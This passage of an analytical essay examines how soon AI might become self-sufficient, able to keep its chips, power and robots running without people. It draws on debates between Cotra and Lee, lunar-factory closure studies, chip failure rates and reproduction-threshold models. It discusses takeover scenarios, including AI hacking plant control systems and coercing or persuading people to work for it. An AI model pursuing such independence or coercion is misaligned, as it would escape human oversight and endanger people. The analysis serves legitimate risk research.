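AI itself has changed much more over the same period. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its main models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that the loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. A lower loss means better predictions. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that this measure is central to AI progress because most other techniques harness intelligence that comes from learning to predict.

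Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data on 13 models. The company had tested the models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. This means the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next piece of code rose by about 2 per cent a year in the first period and about 17 per cent a year in the second.

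This does not mean that AI has become useful seven times as quickly. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that pretraining loss barely changed in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although OpenAI's models improved greatly. Most of that improvement came from later training, which pretraining loss does not measure. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, makes the same point about reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code.

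The recent fall may also be partly a one-off. *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then got the delayed gains all at once. If so, the line should flatten again. Two broader indices of capability show no such break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation for this gap, that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer outputs.

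Other measures also show rapid progress, but less evenly. METR tracks the length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that this length had been doubling every four months, or growing eightfold a year. Gains were weaker where success depends on judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that measurement itself is becoming difficult.

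The fastest economic change may be happening inside the AI companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's main estimate, that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

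A benchmark score can greatly overstate how much useful work AI does. METR's *Notes* describe a test in March 2026 in which software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code changes that passed automatic checks. Anthropic later reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. Thomas Kwa of METR estimated that this plausibly meant each researcher could achieve a bit more than twice as much.

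### Where this leaves the doubling test

The gap between AI's capability and its economic output is clearly wide, though it can't be reduced to a single number because loss, task length and GDP have no common scale. By several measures AI improved faster in 2026 than before, yet three-quarters of American businesses reported no recent use of it and most executives saw no effect on productivity. The second premise requires capability to turn promptly into output, and it has not done so.

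Even so, Christiano's test is still open. In his comment on *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*, he considers the simple case in which AI can substitute perfectly for people, so that total output is human output plus AI output. If AI output triples every year, it grows from about 1 per cent of human output to 100 per cent in four years, which roughly doubles the total. The next year it reaches 300 per cent, and the total doubles again. Tripling is therefore on the boundary between a slow and a fast takeoff. If AI output grows fivefold each year, it adds only a third to the total over four years and then doubles it in the fifth, so the takeoff counts as fast.

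Christiano thought that AI's economic output was more than tripling each year when he wrote. He expected several things to slow that growth, including shortages of capital, limits to investment and the gains from people and AI working together. He thought the biggest question was how much revenue AI would earn before it transformed the economy. In his view, tens of trillions of dollars a year would make a slow takeoff very likely, but with tens or hundreds of billions, whether takeoff would be slow would depend on how one values investment in AI.

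The weak economic effects of 2026 are only slight evidence against him. In the tripling example, AI adds only about 1 per cent to output four years before it doubles output, and surveys at that point might look much like today's. The weak effects do not confirm Kokotajlo's view either, because dangerous skills may also be years away.

The test is more demanding for people who expect AI to be capable of a takeover soon. Suppose someone expects this by the end of 2030, but expects world output to double over four years first. The doubling would have to begin in January 2027. Growth could still start slowly, at 3 per cent in 2027, then 9, 27 and 41 per cent in the following years, but the first abnormal year would be 2028, and full figures for it would not appear until 2029. If growth were still 3 per cent in 2028, output would have to rise by about 37 per cent in both 2029 and 2030. Normal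 growth would not show that AI was still harmless, because GDP does not count AI capabilities that nobody has yet put to use.

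## What AI would need to keep running without people

Economic output is also a poor guide to how far AI could manage without people, which is the subject of the third premise. A bank could hand all its accounting to AI without making AI any better at repairing power lines. To run without people, AI would have to do the narrower set of jobs that keep its hardware powered and replace it when it fails.

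### Self-sufficient AI

In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) considers a set of AI systems together with their chips, the industry that makes and powers those chips, and the robots that maintain that industry. Cotra calls this whole system self-sufficient if "the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely" even if every human dropped dead. Here, "indefinitely" means until growth reaches hard physical limits.

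The definition depends on what people have installed as well as on what AI can do. Suppose AI could run every power plant through robots, but people still do the maintenance by hand. If everyone died, the AI might not build robots quickly enough to save the grid, so it would not count as self-sufficient. Cotra prefers this definition because she expects the AI industry to automate itself soon after it is able to. Few regulations stand in its way, and an AI company with a slow supplier could take over that supplier's work.

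The thought experiment combines three demands that differ greatly in difficulty. The first is to stay powered for the next few weeks. A data centre's backup generators typically have enough fuel for a day or a few days, after which the site needs the grid or its own power plant. People or machines have to deliver fuel and fix faults. A system that shut down most of its computing and kept a few sites running on solar panels and batteries might get through those weeks with little physical work.

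Over decades, every chip, pump, transformer and robot joint wears out, and the system has to make new ones. At first the AIs could multiply without new hardware, by training smaller models to imitate larger ones or by making their code more efficient. Once those gains run out, further growth requires more mines, power plants and chip plants. Cotra adds that the system would have to find substitutes for scarce materials, cope with heat and pollution from its own factories and protect itself against geomagnetic storms.

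For chips, the relation between the last two demands is simple. If N is the number of working chips, λ the share that fails each year and P the number made each year, then

change in N per year = P − λN

The stock holds steady when P equals λN and grows when P is larger. If P is zero, the stock shrinks, but perhaps slowly.

Cotra's definition requires a system to grow. A system that only maintained itself would not meet it, but could outlast humanity by centuries. An AI weighing whether it could survive without people might need even less, only the ability to become self-sufficient before its existing equipment failed.

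### The AI production stack

The AI production stack is everything needed to make and run AI. It starts with mines, including a few that supply quartz pure enough for making semiconductors. Some large mines already use driverless trucks, but people still set explosives, change tyres and repair crushers. Furnaces turn quartz into silicon, and chemical plants purify it. Other factories melt the purified silicon, draw it into a single crystal and slice it into wafers. Workers there clean furnaces, replace linings and deal with bad batches. People do similar work at the plants that supply gases, acids and light-sensitive coatings.

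Chip plants print circuits on wafers, which machines carry from tool to tool. Lee supposes most of the routine work is already automated. People still handle the faults. They diagnose drifting machines, replace parts and adjust settings, day and night. Other plants join the chips to memory and package them, and workers elsewhere assemble servers and cable them together.

Data centres need builders, electricians and pipefitters before they open. Once they are running, technicians replace failed servers and maintain the cooling pumps, fans and chillers. Power comes from plants whose staff inspect boilers and turbines or refuel reactors, over lines that crews repair after storms. These stages are spread over several continents, so sailors, dockers and lorry drivers move goods between them. In a self-sufficient system, robots would take over much of this work, but the system would then also depend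 on the robots' own suppliers. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* identifies high-precision reducers, a type of gearbox, as the main part in short supply, with enough for roughly 500,000 humanoid robots a year.

It is hard to say where the stack ends. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate between Cotra and Lee, asked how anyone could separate the chips and energy that support AI from the rest of the economy. A chip plant needs pumps, the pump factory needs bearings, and the bearing factory needs special steel and grease. None of these firms has much reason to think of itself as part of the AI industry.

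### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Cotra grades each sector by what would happen if the people left. In Planned Obsolescence, she names three points on the way to full automation.

A sector reaches adequacy when its machines can produce something without people, even if output falls by 99 per cent. Farming has not reached adequacy, because its machines would harvest nothing alone. The losses from removing only a sector's machines and only its people can add up to more than 100 per cent, because each makes the other more productive.

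A sector reaches parity when losing the AI would hurt it more than losing all the humans. People may still be better at many important tasks then, and losing them would still hurt the sector. It reaches supremacy when output would rise if the people left, as in chess. A human paired with a chess program can draw against another program by deferring to their own program on every move, but the human contributes nothing, so anyone who wanted the most wins per dollar would leave the human out.

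Cotra applies the scale to AI research and to AI production, which covers the whole stack. She thinks research is already close to adequacy and would not be totally shocked if it had already reached that point. Tens of thousands of AI agents writing huge amounts of bad code might advance the field a little over years, but she thinks they would more likely get stuck within weeks. She expects research adequacy within a couple of years, parity perhaps two years later, and supremacy within a year after that. At parity, AI research would in effect have millions of researchers instead of today's thousands.

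Production would follow. By then AI should need far less data to learn new skills, including mining, electrical work and chip making, so Cotra thinks the main remaining work would be installing it in enough places and building enough robots and other machinery for it to operate. Production supremacy goes well beyond bare self-sufficiency. By that stage, she expects armies to be fully automated and thinks AI systems could trivially take over if they tried.

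Counting workers can give a misleading picture of how much AI still depends on people. A firm keeps an employee for as long as the employee adds more than the wage, which may be true until AI is close to supremacy. To keep running without people, AI only needs to be nearer to adequacy. A chip plant could therefore still be fully staffed years after its machines became able to operate, however poorly, without anyone. Normal operations wouldn't reveal this ability because, as Cotra observes of research, no one would bother to hand work over to AI as soon as it could barely do it.

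The low end of the scale also leaves out how sectors depend on each other. A chip plant might be adequate in Cotra's sense because its machines could run it alone, but still stop within a month because it ran out of a filter that only people make. To keep running without people, each sector has to be adequate using inputs from other sectors that also run without people.

### Closure, and the last few per cent

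Engineers met this problem when they asked whether a factory could build a copy of itself. The mathematician John von Neumann imagined a machine floating in a sea of spare parts. It reads a tape of instructions, picks up parts one at a time and throws back the wrong ones. Once it has assembled a second machine, it copies the tape into that machine and switches it on. Freitas and Zachary (1981) list von Neumann's requirements for such a machine. It must be able to carry out any computation, handle the kinds of material it is made of, and build any finite machine from a given set of parts. It must also be made of those parts itself.

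A machine that copies itself is logically possible, but von Neumann's machine does not have to make its own parts. By that standard, a robot that completes an identical robot by inserting one fuse would also count as reproducing.

A system's closure is the share of its materials, parts and tools that it can make itself. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes the work of a NASA team that spent the summer of 1980 designing a factory for the Moon, which would start from a 100-ton "seed". The team asked whether the factory could make every kind of part, in sufficient numbers and fast enough. Wherever it could not, the team had to add a machine, whose parts might require further machines.

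This process ends only if the additions shrink. If every part on the list brings in r new parts on average, and each of those brings in r more, the full list is

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r)

times as long as the original. With r at 0.5 it doubles, with r at 0.9 it grows tenfold, and with r at 1 or above it never ends. The existing world economy proves that a complete list is possible, since people make all their machines with other machines. But Freitas and Gilbreath report that the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy was unknown.

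The team did calculate how much lunar soil a factory would have to dig up to obtain its materials. For each chemical element,

R = O / (E × I)

where R is the kilograms of soil needed per kilogram of machinery, O the element's share of the machinery, I its share of the soil and E the fraction that the factory manages to extract, which the team took to be 0.93. Iron makes up 13.2 per cent of the soil in the Moon's dark plains, and copper 14.4 parts per million. If a machine were 60 per cent iron and 1 per cent copper, its iron would require about 5 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machine, and its copper about 750.

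A factory that dug only 5 kilograms would get all its iron but less than 1 per cent of its copper. If the other materials were as easy to find as iron, it would reach 99 per cent closure by weight but lack the copper for its motor windings.

The NASA team found this pattern in all three of its estimates. A factory could reach 90 per cent closure with 2 to 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product. Full closure took 45 kilograms for a design restricted to 18 elements, and 2,984 for one with the 84 elements used in American industry. The team suggested it might be cheaper to stop at 90 or 95 per cent and import the rest as "vitamins".

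Earth's copper ores are hundreds of times richer than lunar soil, so these figures overstate how hard it would be for an AI to get raw materials here. Precision parts would be a greater difficulty. *Are self replicating machines feasible* sets out the strict requirement that the factory make every component of itself and every tool used to make those components. Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016), in *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, consider nearly full closure vastly easier than full closure because chips require such heavy and advanced equipment. *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016) describes an earlier design with 80 per cent closure, and notes that reaching 100 per cent would take more kinds of manufacturing process, which would make the factory heavier.

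Metzger and colleagues propose building a self-sufficient lunar industry in stages. People would send as little as 12 tons of equipment to the Moon over about twenty years. Those machines would build cruder ones, two and a half times as heavy because the local alloys are poor, and later generations would recover the lost quality. The share of electronics made on the Moon would rise from 90 per cent to 95, then 99, then 100. The machines that print the first lunar chips would themselves run on chips from Earth. The proposal is based on a spreadsheet model that Metzger and colleagues call very rough, and the model leaves out the cost of developing the technology.

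The system needs more imported complex parts as it grows. An industry of 100 tons with 99 per cent closure needs one imported ton to double in size. Ten doublings later, it needs about a thousand imported tons to double again. If nobody is left to send these parts, growth stops at once, though existing machines keep running until they break.

*Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) therefore treats dependence as a matter of degree, falling as closure rises and local factories make more of the complex parts. On Earth, an AI without people would still have the chips and machines they had left behind, which would be something like the imports in these lunar plans.

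### How small the base could be

A machine economy could stop producing most of what today's economy makes. It would have no use for food, clothes, hospitals or family cars. AIs could also stop answering questions from more than a billion people, which would free much of the world's AI computing for their own purposes.

An AI system might also be able to run on worse chips. The most advanced chips depend on machines that print with extreme ultraviolet light, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Chip makers managed without these machines until the late 2010s, and many older plants still work. Metzger and colleagues similarly allow for the first chips made on the Moon to have fewer transistors than Earth's, as long as they work well enough for machinery designed around them. Older chips would need more electricity for the same work, but the system could also run more slowly if speed didn't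 matter.

Abandoned cities would supply copper from buildings and steel from cars, which might allow some mines to stay shut for decades. Warehouses would hold spare parts, and broken servers would provide more.

These savings reduce the quantity of goods needed much more than the variety. One chip plant needs nearly as many kinds of equipment as fifty do. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) lists stages of the hardware supply chain that cannot replace one another. TSMC of Taiwan is central to advanced chip manufacturing and packaging, and a small group of Korean and American firms makes the fast memory that AI chips require. The paper also cites an OECD warning that total market shares can understate dependence on inputs with no ready substitute. Losing the supplier of a single valve could halt production even if that supplier earns almost none of the industry's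 revenue.

Older chips can be made without some of these suppliers, but the plants that make them still use pure gases, vacuum pumps and precise optics. Scrap would supply only the materials that machines could sort and refine to the necessary purity.

Yamakawa (2024), in *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI*, listed 21 technologies that a self-sustaining AI would need, from repairing itself to finding energy and managing spare parts, and asked several language models to rate how hard each would be with and without human help. By these ratings, complete independence could take over a century at the current level of technology, and much less with human help. The opinions of 2024 chatbots are weak evidence about engineering. The list is more useful because it includes basic jobs, such as storing parts and keeping out weather and animals, that discussions of superhuman AI tend to skip.

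### How long the chips would last

If the AI could not make chips straight away, it would have to live on the existing stock. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that a cluster of 3,000 AI chips ran for 56.6 hours, at best, between failures. That comes to about 155 failures a year, or 5.2 for every 100 chips. Many of them would be interruptions that a restart could clear. If every one destroyed a chip for good, and the rate stayed the same as the chips aged, the number left after t years would be

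N(t) = N₀ × e^(−0.052t)

where N₀ is the number at the start. Half would remain after 13 years and a tenth after 44.

The result depends heavily on this assumption, as two other rates show. AI Impacts' estimate that a chip lasts five to seven years implies that about 17 per cent fail annually. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* also describes a Meta training run that used 992 older chips and had to restart about every 14 hours, or about 63 interruptions a year per 100 chips.

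| Chips lost each year, per 100 working | Half are left after | A tenth are left after |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2 (the 3,000-chip cluster) | 13 years | 44 years |
| 17 (a six-year average life) | 4 years | 14 years |
| 63 (Meta's run, if no chip ever recovered) | 1 year | under 4 years |

The last row is far too pessimistic, since Meta's chips returned to service after most of those restarts, but it does show what would happen to a system that could not clear its own faults. The second row may be the best guide for chips in constant heavy use. Chips kept switched off as spares should last longer.

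Not every surviving chip would be usable. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (2025) used two and a half years of errors in one large American system to estimate that operators would need 5 to 20 per cent spare capacity to handle failures. The network should hold up better. At Alibaba, about 0.05 per cent of the switches connecting each rack of servers had a serious error in a given month, or 0.6 per cent a year. Pumps, power converters and batteries might well fail before the chips or the switches.

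If a tenth of today's chips were enough to direct the robots and do the research, the AI would have between 14 and 44 years to restart chip production, and it would not have to restore the old output. Suppose the original stock equalled two years of production and the new plants made 1 per cent as many chips as before. By the equation given earlier, that output would sustain P/λ chips. At a loss of 5.2 per cent a year, this is 0.19 years of the old production, or nearly a tenth of the original stock. At 17 per cent a year, it is about 3 per cent of the stock. Barely adequate production could therefore keep a much smaller AI population running, provided the new chips were about as good as the old.

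### How many people AI needs

Cotra would like to track how many people today's AI population could not keep running without. In her debate with Lee, she guessed tens of millions and Lee agreed, though neither had counted. Cotra wants someone to map the AI stack and record what people and robots do at each stage, so that others could see the number fall.

She thinks the number of people needed could fall to thousands while millions of robots did the rest, much as a few workers in a nearly automatic factory still pick things up and put them down. Lee disagrees, because work such as mining, logging and running cables through crawl spaces is scattered across the world, and for many of these jobs a robot may do 99 per cent but still need a person on site for the rest. If a resource comes from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine. Lee was unsure whether the total would be millions or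 hundreds of millions.

Freitas and Zachary describe a Japanese government study from the 1970s that imagined a factory run by 10 people instead of about 750. The same 75-fold reduction across the whole stack would cut its workforce from 30 million to 400,000. Cutting it to 3,000 would require a 10,000-fold reduction.

Geography sets another limit. Staffing one post day and night takes about five people, so 3,000 people could cover 600 posts. That is very few for today's stack but might be plenty for a minimal one. Lee was considering the many products of a modern civilisation, so the two estimates would be closer if the AI needed only a small share of them.

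Lee also expects firms to use labour savings to expand. Bolting a simple robot to the floor and paying a person to bring it boxes is often cheaper than buying a robot that can also fetch the boxes. A firm might automate 95 or 99 per cent of a job this way and then build more factories. If machines did 99 per cent of the work on each chip but output rose a hundredfold, the industry would employ as many people as before.

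Cotra answers that general-purpose robots will take over the remaining tasks together. Programmers once automated arithmetic and chess one at a time, but language models learned to code, converse and write essays at around the same time, from broad training. If robots develop similarly, they could take over the last 1 per cent of many different jobs within a short period. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes the result as an industrial base that grows itself, though people would have to help build the first capable robots, perhaps under the direction of AI.

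The two agree on a halfway stage. Lee thinks an AI could run a society through people who wear cameras and earpieces and do exactly as they are told, a decade or more before robots can replace them. He hopes nobody would put up with it, and he thinks it would take tens of millions of people, not a thousand. Such an AI would still need people's physical labor but not their expertise, so it could replace one worker with almost any other, which would matter a great deal if it tried to recruit or coerce them.

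### Restarting a chip plant from textbooks

Expertise is hardest to replace in chip making. Lee guesses that humanity might need decades to restart the industry without its workers, because they have never written down some of what they know. In Taiwan, thousands of people each look after something very specific, such as the settings that keep one machine from spoiling its wafers. Without these people, the machines and manuals would remain, but the knowledge of which settings work might be lost.

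Cotra replies that AI will have learned this knowledge from practice before anyone disappears, since a company could make money by automating a Taiwanese technician's work. She also argues that a sufficiently general AI would read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

Lee doubted the first reply. Replacing the workers would save their salaries, but he did not see why it would make a plant run much faster, and without that the profits might be modest. Collier pointed out that efforts to make more chips in the United States keep running short of trained people. Cotra added that AI companies were already straining TSMC's capacity, so the gain would be more plants as well as cheaper labour. Lee accepted that more plants would be profitable, but he suspected that the obstacle in America was a lack of expertise that is hard to write down, which is also the hardest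 kind to automate.

Lee's thought experiment assumes worse conditions than Cotra's forecast, because the workers vanish before any machine has learned from them. Cotra assumes years in which AI takes over one task after another while the experts are still there to correct it. An AI that had spent those years inside the plants would begin with much of the knowledge Lee says would be lost, while one that had only read about the plants would have to rediscover that knowledge, and every failed experiment would use up time and materials.

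How much that delay matters depends on how quickly the stock of chips shrinks. If relearning took twenty years, a stock that lost 5.2 per cent a year would still have about a third of its chips at the end. At 17 per cent a year it would have about 3 per cent, and the AI might no longer have enough computing power to finish relearning.

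## How steady progress could end dependence suddenly

Even if AI improves at a steady rate, machines can do a growing share of the work of running mines, power plants and chip factories and still depend entirely on people. They can also become independent while their share is still small. The third premise relies on the kind of reasoning that would put machines doing 60 per cent of this work 60 per cent of the way to managing without people.

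### The reproduction threshold

Robots wear out, so without people a robot population lasts only if it builds its own replacements. Suppose each generation, working unaided, replaces 95 per cent of itself. After 50 generations, about 8 per cent of the original number are left. If each generation replaces 105 per cent of itself, the number grows about elevenfold in the same time. Engineers might make that ten-point improvement gradually over several years, yet it makes the difference between a population that dies out and one that keeps growing.

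In his 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky made a similar point by comparing AI that improves itself to a nuclear chain reaction. A splitting uranium atom releases neutrons, which can split other atoms. The multiplication factor is the size of each generation of neutrons relative to the one before. The reaction dies away if this factor is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. Yudkowsky granted that somebody had an almost critical pile of uranium before the first critical one, but only by an hour. He saw "a very huge gap in output behavior" between factors of 0.999 and 1.001.

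*The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, another page accompanying *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes how the physicist Enrico Fermi ran that first reactor under a Chicago sports stand in 1942. Fermi had a control rod pulled out another twelve inches, which raised the neutron multiplication factor to 1.0006. Radioactivity then doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, increasing about 16,000-fold, until Fermi shut the reactor down.

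The best reply to the threshold argument is that growth just above the threshold is usually slow. If each generation is 1.0006 times the size of the last, doubling takes about 1,155 generations. The number of neutrons in the pile doubled in two minutes because an average generation lasted about a tenth of a second. Robots with the same growth per generation and a generation of one year would need more than 1,100 years to double. Even if each generation were 105 per cent the size of the last, growing elevenfold would take about 500 years with ten-year generations. Crossing the threshold would reverse the long-run outcome but cause little visible change that year.

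*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) identifies generation time, the time each round of the feedback loop takes, as a neglected factor in models of AI that improves AI. If generation time is fixed, growth can become extremely fast, but the growth curve never becomes vertical, however large the improvements are. It can become vertical only if the generations keep getting shorter.

Generation time can also change abruptly. Chicago Pile-1 would have exploded if Fermi had raised the factor by a further 0.65 per cent. About that share of the neutrons emerge late, some by many seconds, and a reaction that can grow without them no longer has to wait for them. A machine economy's generation time would also fall abruptly if it found a way round its slowest step, such as building a new chip plant.

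Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel (2026), in *When will androids outnumber humans?*, work out the threshold for humanoid robots. In their model, the multiplication factor is

M = (b / d) × e^(Ka)

where b is the number of new robots that each robot helps to make in a year while robots are few, d is the share that retire each year, and a is the number of robots in billions. K expresses how each robot's productivity changes as the total grows. It is positive if robots work better as part of a larger robot industry, and negative if they get in each other's way or run short of materials.

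Suppose robots last ten years on average, so d is 0.1, and suppose b is 0.095. A small population would then replace only 95 per cent of its losses. If K is 0.1, however, M reaches 1 at about 510 million robots. Left alone, 400 million robots would slowly die out, while 600 million of the same robots would slowly multiply. A steady rise in numbers could therefore take the population past the threshold without any improvement in technology. Nobody has measured K, so these figures only illustrate the mechanism.

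The point at which robots make enough robots to replace their own losses would be even harder to see while people are still making robots too. In Zaccone and colleagues' scenario, which is based on market forecasts, factories organised by people bring the total to a billion robots in 2050 and are still adding nearly 10 per cent a year. If the number of robots made by robots rose from 95 to 105 per cent of the number lost, the growth rate would change by about one percentage point. Zaccone and colleagues add that robots could come to make most new robots while people still greatly outnumbered them.

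A single multiplication factor can also hide shortages of particular parts. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) points out that surplus steel cannot replace missing electronics or actuators, the parts that make a machine move. If robots made 120 per cent of the frames they needed but only 90 per cent of the motors, their numbers would eventually shrink by a tenth each generation. Making more motors could then turn that decline into growth, even though total output had barely changed.

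The quality of what machines build also has a threshold. Von Neumann argued in his 1949 lectures, published in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, that machines below a certain complexity can make only machines simpler than themselves. Above that level, they can make machines as complex as themselves or more so, and the process can become "explosive". He guessed that the minimum was in the millions of parts, if the parts were simple. A robot population could build 105 replacements for every 100 robots it lost and still fail if each generation's tools were slightly less precise than the last.

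### The last necessary tasks

Suppose that making AI chips takes 100 tasks, each needing equal labour, and that production stops if any one of them goes undone. Machines do 50 of the tasks at first and take over seven more each year. The human share of the labour falls steadily, from 50 per cent to 43, 36, 29, 22, 15, 8 and 1, but production would still stop if people vanished in any of those years. The next year, machines take over the last task and production no longer depends on people.

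Economists call such tasks weak links. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, build a model of growth in which every task is essential. One simple version of their formula is

Y = 1 / (1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + 1/Y₃ + …)

where Y is total output and each numbered Y is the output of one task. If any task produces nothing, total output is zero. If machines do every task but one in unlimited quantities, total output equals whatever that last task produces.

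Jones and Tonetti use the model to forecast growth with people still at work. In one simulation, AI makes the whole economy develop as fast as the computer industry has. Growth speeds up for decades but explodes only around 2060, when machines take over the last weak links. In a simulation based on the record of American business as a whole, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. The same structure would limit an AI left without people much more severely, because the tasks that people did would stop altogether.

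Firms may have little reason to automate those tasks. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) argues that raising AI's accuracy from good to near-perfect can cost orders of magnitude more than making it good. A firm therefore often does best to let AI handle most of a task and pay people to do the rest. The saving from removing the last worker may never cover the cost of automating that remainder. If so, the human share could stay at 1 per cent for years, and AI would still be unable to do the work alone.

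Cotra replies that a sufficiently general AI would do the missing tasks badly at first and then improve. In the example, suppose robots can move freely between tasks but need a hundred times as much labour as people for any task that people still do. If people vanished with one human task left, each unit of output would take 99 + 100 = 199 units of labour instead of 100, so output would fall by about half.

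| Human share of labour | Output without people if robots cannot do the remaining tasks | Output without people if robots need 100 times the labour for them |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1% |
| 22% | 0 | 3% |
| 8% | 0 | 10% |
| 1% | 0 | 50% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

On these assumptions, independence begins early and rises gradually, though most of the rise comes near the end. When people still do half the labour, the machines could already keep a tiny industry going by themselves.

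The reply is most convincing where doing a job badly means doing it slowly or wastefully. Extra labour does not help when work must meet a minimum standard. A chip plant with slightly dirty air may produce no working chips, however many robots clean it. The AI would also have to learn before its spare parts ran out. Cotra is probably right about most construction and transport work, but chip making has many tasks with a strict minimum standard, so independence there could still arrive abruptly.

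The final step would be more abrupt if general-purpose robots took over the remaining jobs at about the same time, as Cotra expects. AI would become independent sooner, and people would not see the gradual series of replacements they might otherwise have watched.

### Capability that nobody has used yet

AI may be able to do a job before anyone lets it. A power company might own robots that AI could use to maintain a plant, but require its staff to do the repairs. If the company changed that rule, the plant's dependence on people could fall sharply that day without any improvement in the AI. An AI that broke into the control systems could cause the same change without the company's consent.

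A change this quick is possible only where the machines are already in place. If a plant has no robots, permission alone achieves little, because somebody has to build and deliver them first. The size of the possible jump depends on how many capable machines exist for AI to use.

In their debate, Cotra and Lee disagreed about why humanoid robots are not yet very useful. Cotra leans towards thinking the main reason is their software, in which case a better model could make thousands of existing robots useful at about the same time. Lee thinks the bodies are a serious problem too. Human hands have many touch sensors and move very precisely. A robot may also run for only an hour or two before it needs charging. If a motor in its elbow wears out after a week, better software won't make the motor last for years.

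Cotra expects firms to automate work within a couple of years of being able to. She says AI companies already automate as much of their own research as they can, and she guesses that chip designers do the same. If AI takes several more years to acquire the remaining skills, earlier systems will have automated much of the industry by then, so firms could fit the newest model into arrangements that already work.

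This is a good reason to expect a short gap in AI laboratories and data centres. It is a weaker reason to expect one in the electricity grid, where regulators and public utilities influence decisions, or among small suppliers deep in the supply chain, which a self-sufficient system needs as much as it needs the laboratories.

Even a short delay in deployment can also leave a large gap between the AI in use and the AI available. At the pace METR measured in 2026, the length of the tasks AI can complete would grow 64-fold during a two-year delay. If factories were already full of robots running older software, an update could deliver much of that improvement at once. Quick deployment would leave less capability unused, but it would also put in place the machines that a later update could suddenly improve.

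Unused skills are also unproven. An AI that had never run a power plant would probably run into unforeseen problems, and a fault could shut the plant down before the AI learned to fix it. Letting the AI practise on a few plants would reduce that risk, but it would also let people observe what the AI could do.

### Technologies that bypass existing industry

All this assumes that AI would run something like today's mines and factories. Bacteria copy themselves within hours from common materials, without mines, factories or an international supply chain. Cotra thinks AI might develop tiny self-copying machines, which could have the same advantage.

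People would take part in the laboratory research, but no one could tell from AI's share of mining or manufacturing how far that research had progressed. Growth just above the reproduction threshold would also no longer be slow. With a surplus of 5 per cent per generation, a population doubles in about 14 generations, which is about 140 years for robots that take ten years to replace themselves and about two weeks for machines that take one day.

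Lee thinks this might require a different kind of technology that would take decades to develop. He compares it to flight, where aircraft outperform birds in some respects, but nobody knows how to build a machine that has a bird's energy efficiency and can land on a branch. A cut finger also heals itself, and ordinary manufacturing has no equivalent. Lee still expects that enough clever AIs would probably find a way. He and Cotra disagree about how quickly AI far more intelligent than the best scientists could invent radically new technology.

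Biology shows that self-copying machinery can exist, but not how long it would take to design. Sceptics of a quick route add that experiments take time. AlphaZero could play unlimited games against itself, each with an exact result, and losing did no harm. But a laboratory has to wait for cells to grow or materials to form, and a failed experiment may show little about what went wrong. Simulation could replace some of this work, but only if it accurately models processes that nobody yet understands.

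Byrnes thinks AI would not depend on people for long even if no such technology appeared. He expects that the fast-learning, one-chip AI he has in mind could at first get people to work for it by paying, persuading or threatening them. To show why it would not need them permanently, he imagines that everyone on Earth has died, leaving a single AI as clever as von Neumann with one chip, one solar panel and two robots.

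The robots look for more chips and solar panels, and each working set runs another copy of the AI. They also repair each other and build more robots from scavenged parts. Byrnes argues that the robots need not be sophisticated, because people can already cook a meal by remote control with a $20,000 robot that has no fingers. Solar panels can last 30 years, and chips might last for decades if the AI kept them cool and free of dust. The AI could find hundreds of millions of chips in homes and data centres.

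One critic objected that the electricity grid would collapse within days and that power stations would break down within weeks or months. Byrnes had given his hypothetical AI a solar panel for that reason. Many home solar systems switch off when the grid fails, but he thinks a good electrical engineer could get round this with car batteries and wire. One panel would not be enough, but the power needed is modest. A data-centre chip that draws 700 watts day and night would need about ten ordinary rooftop panels. The critic then agreed that an AI independent of the grid could rebuild, though slowly and painfully.

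The time needed to restart chip production matters a great deal because existing chips would keep failing. The critic had earlier guessed that AIs would need at least 300 years before they could sustain robot production if they had not automated the economy first. If restarting chip production took as long, even 300 million chips, failing at 5.2 per cent a year, would dwindle to about 50. Chips in storage should last longer, but the AIs could not rely on them for centuries.

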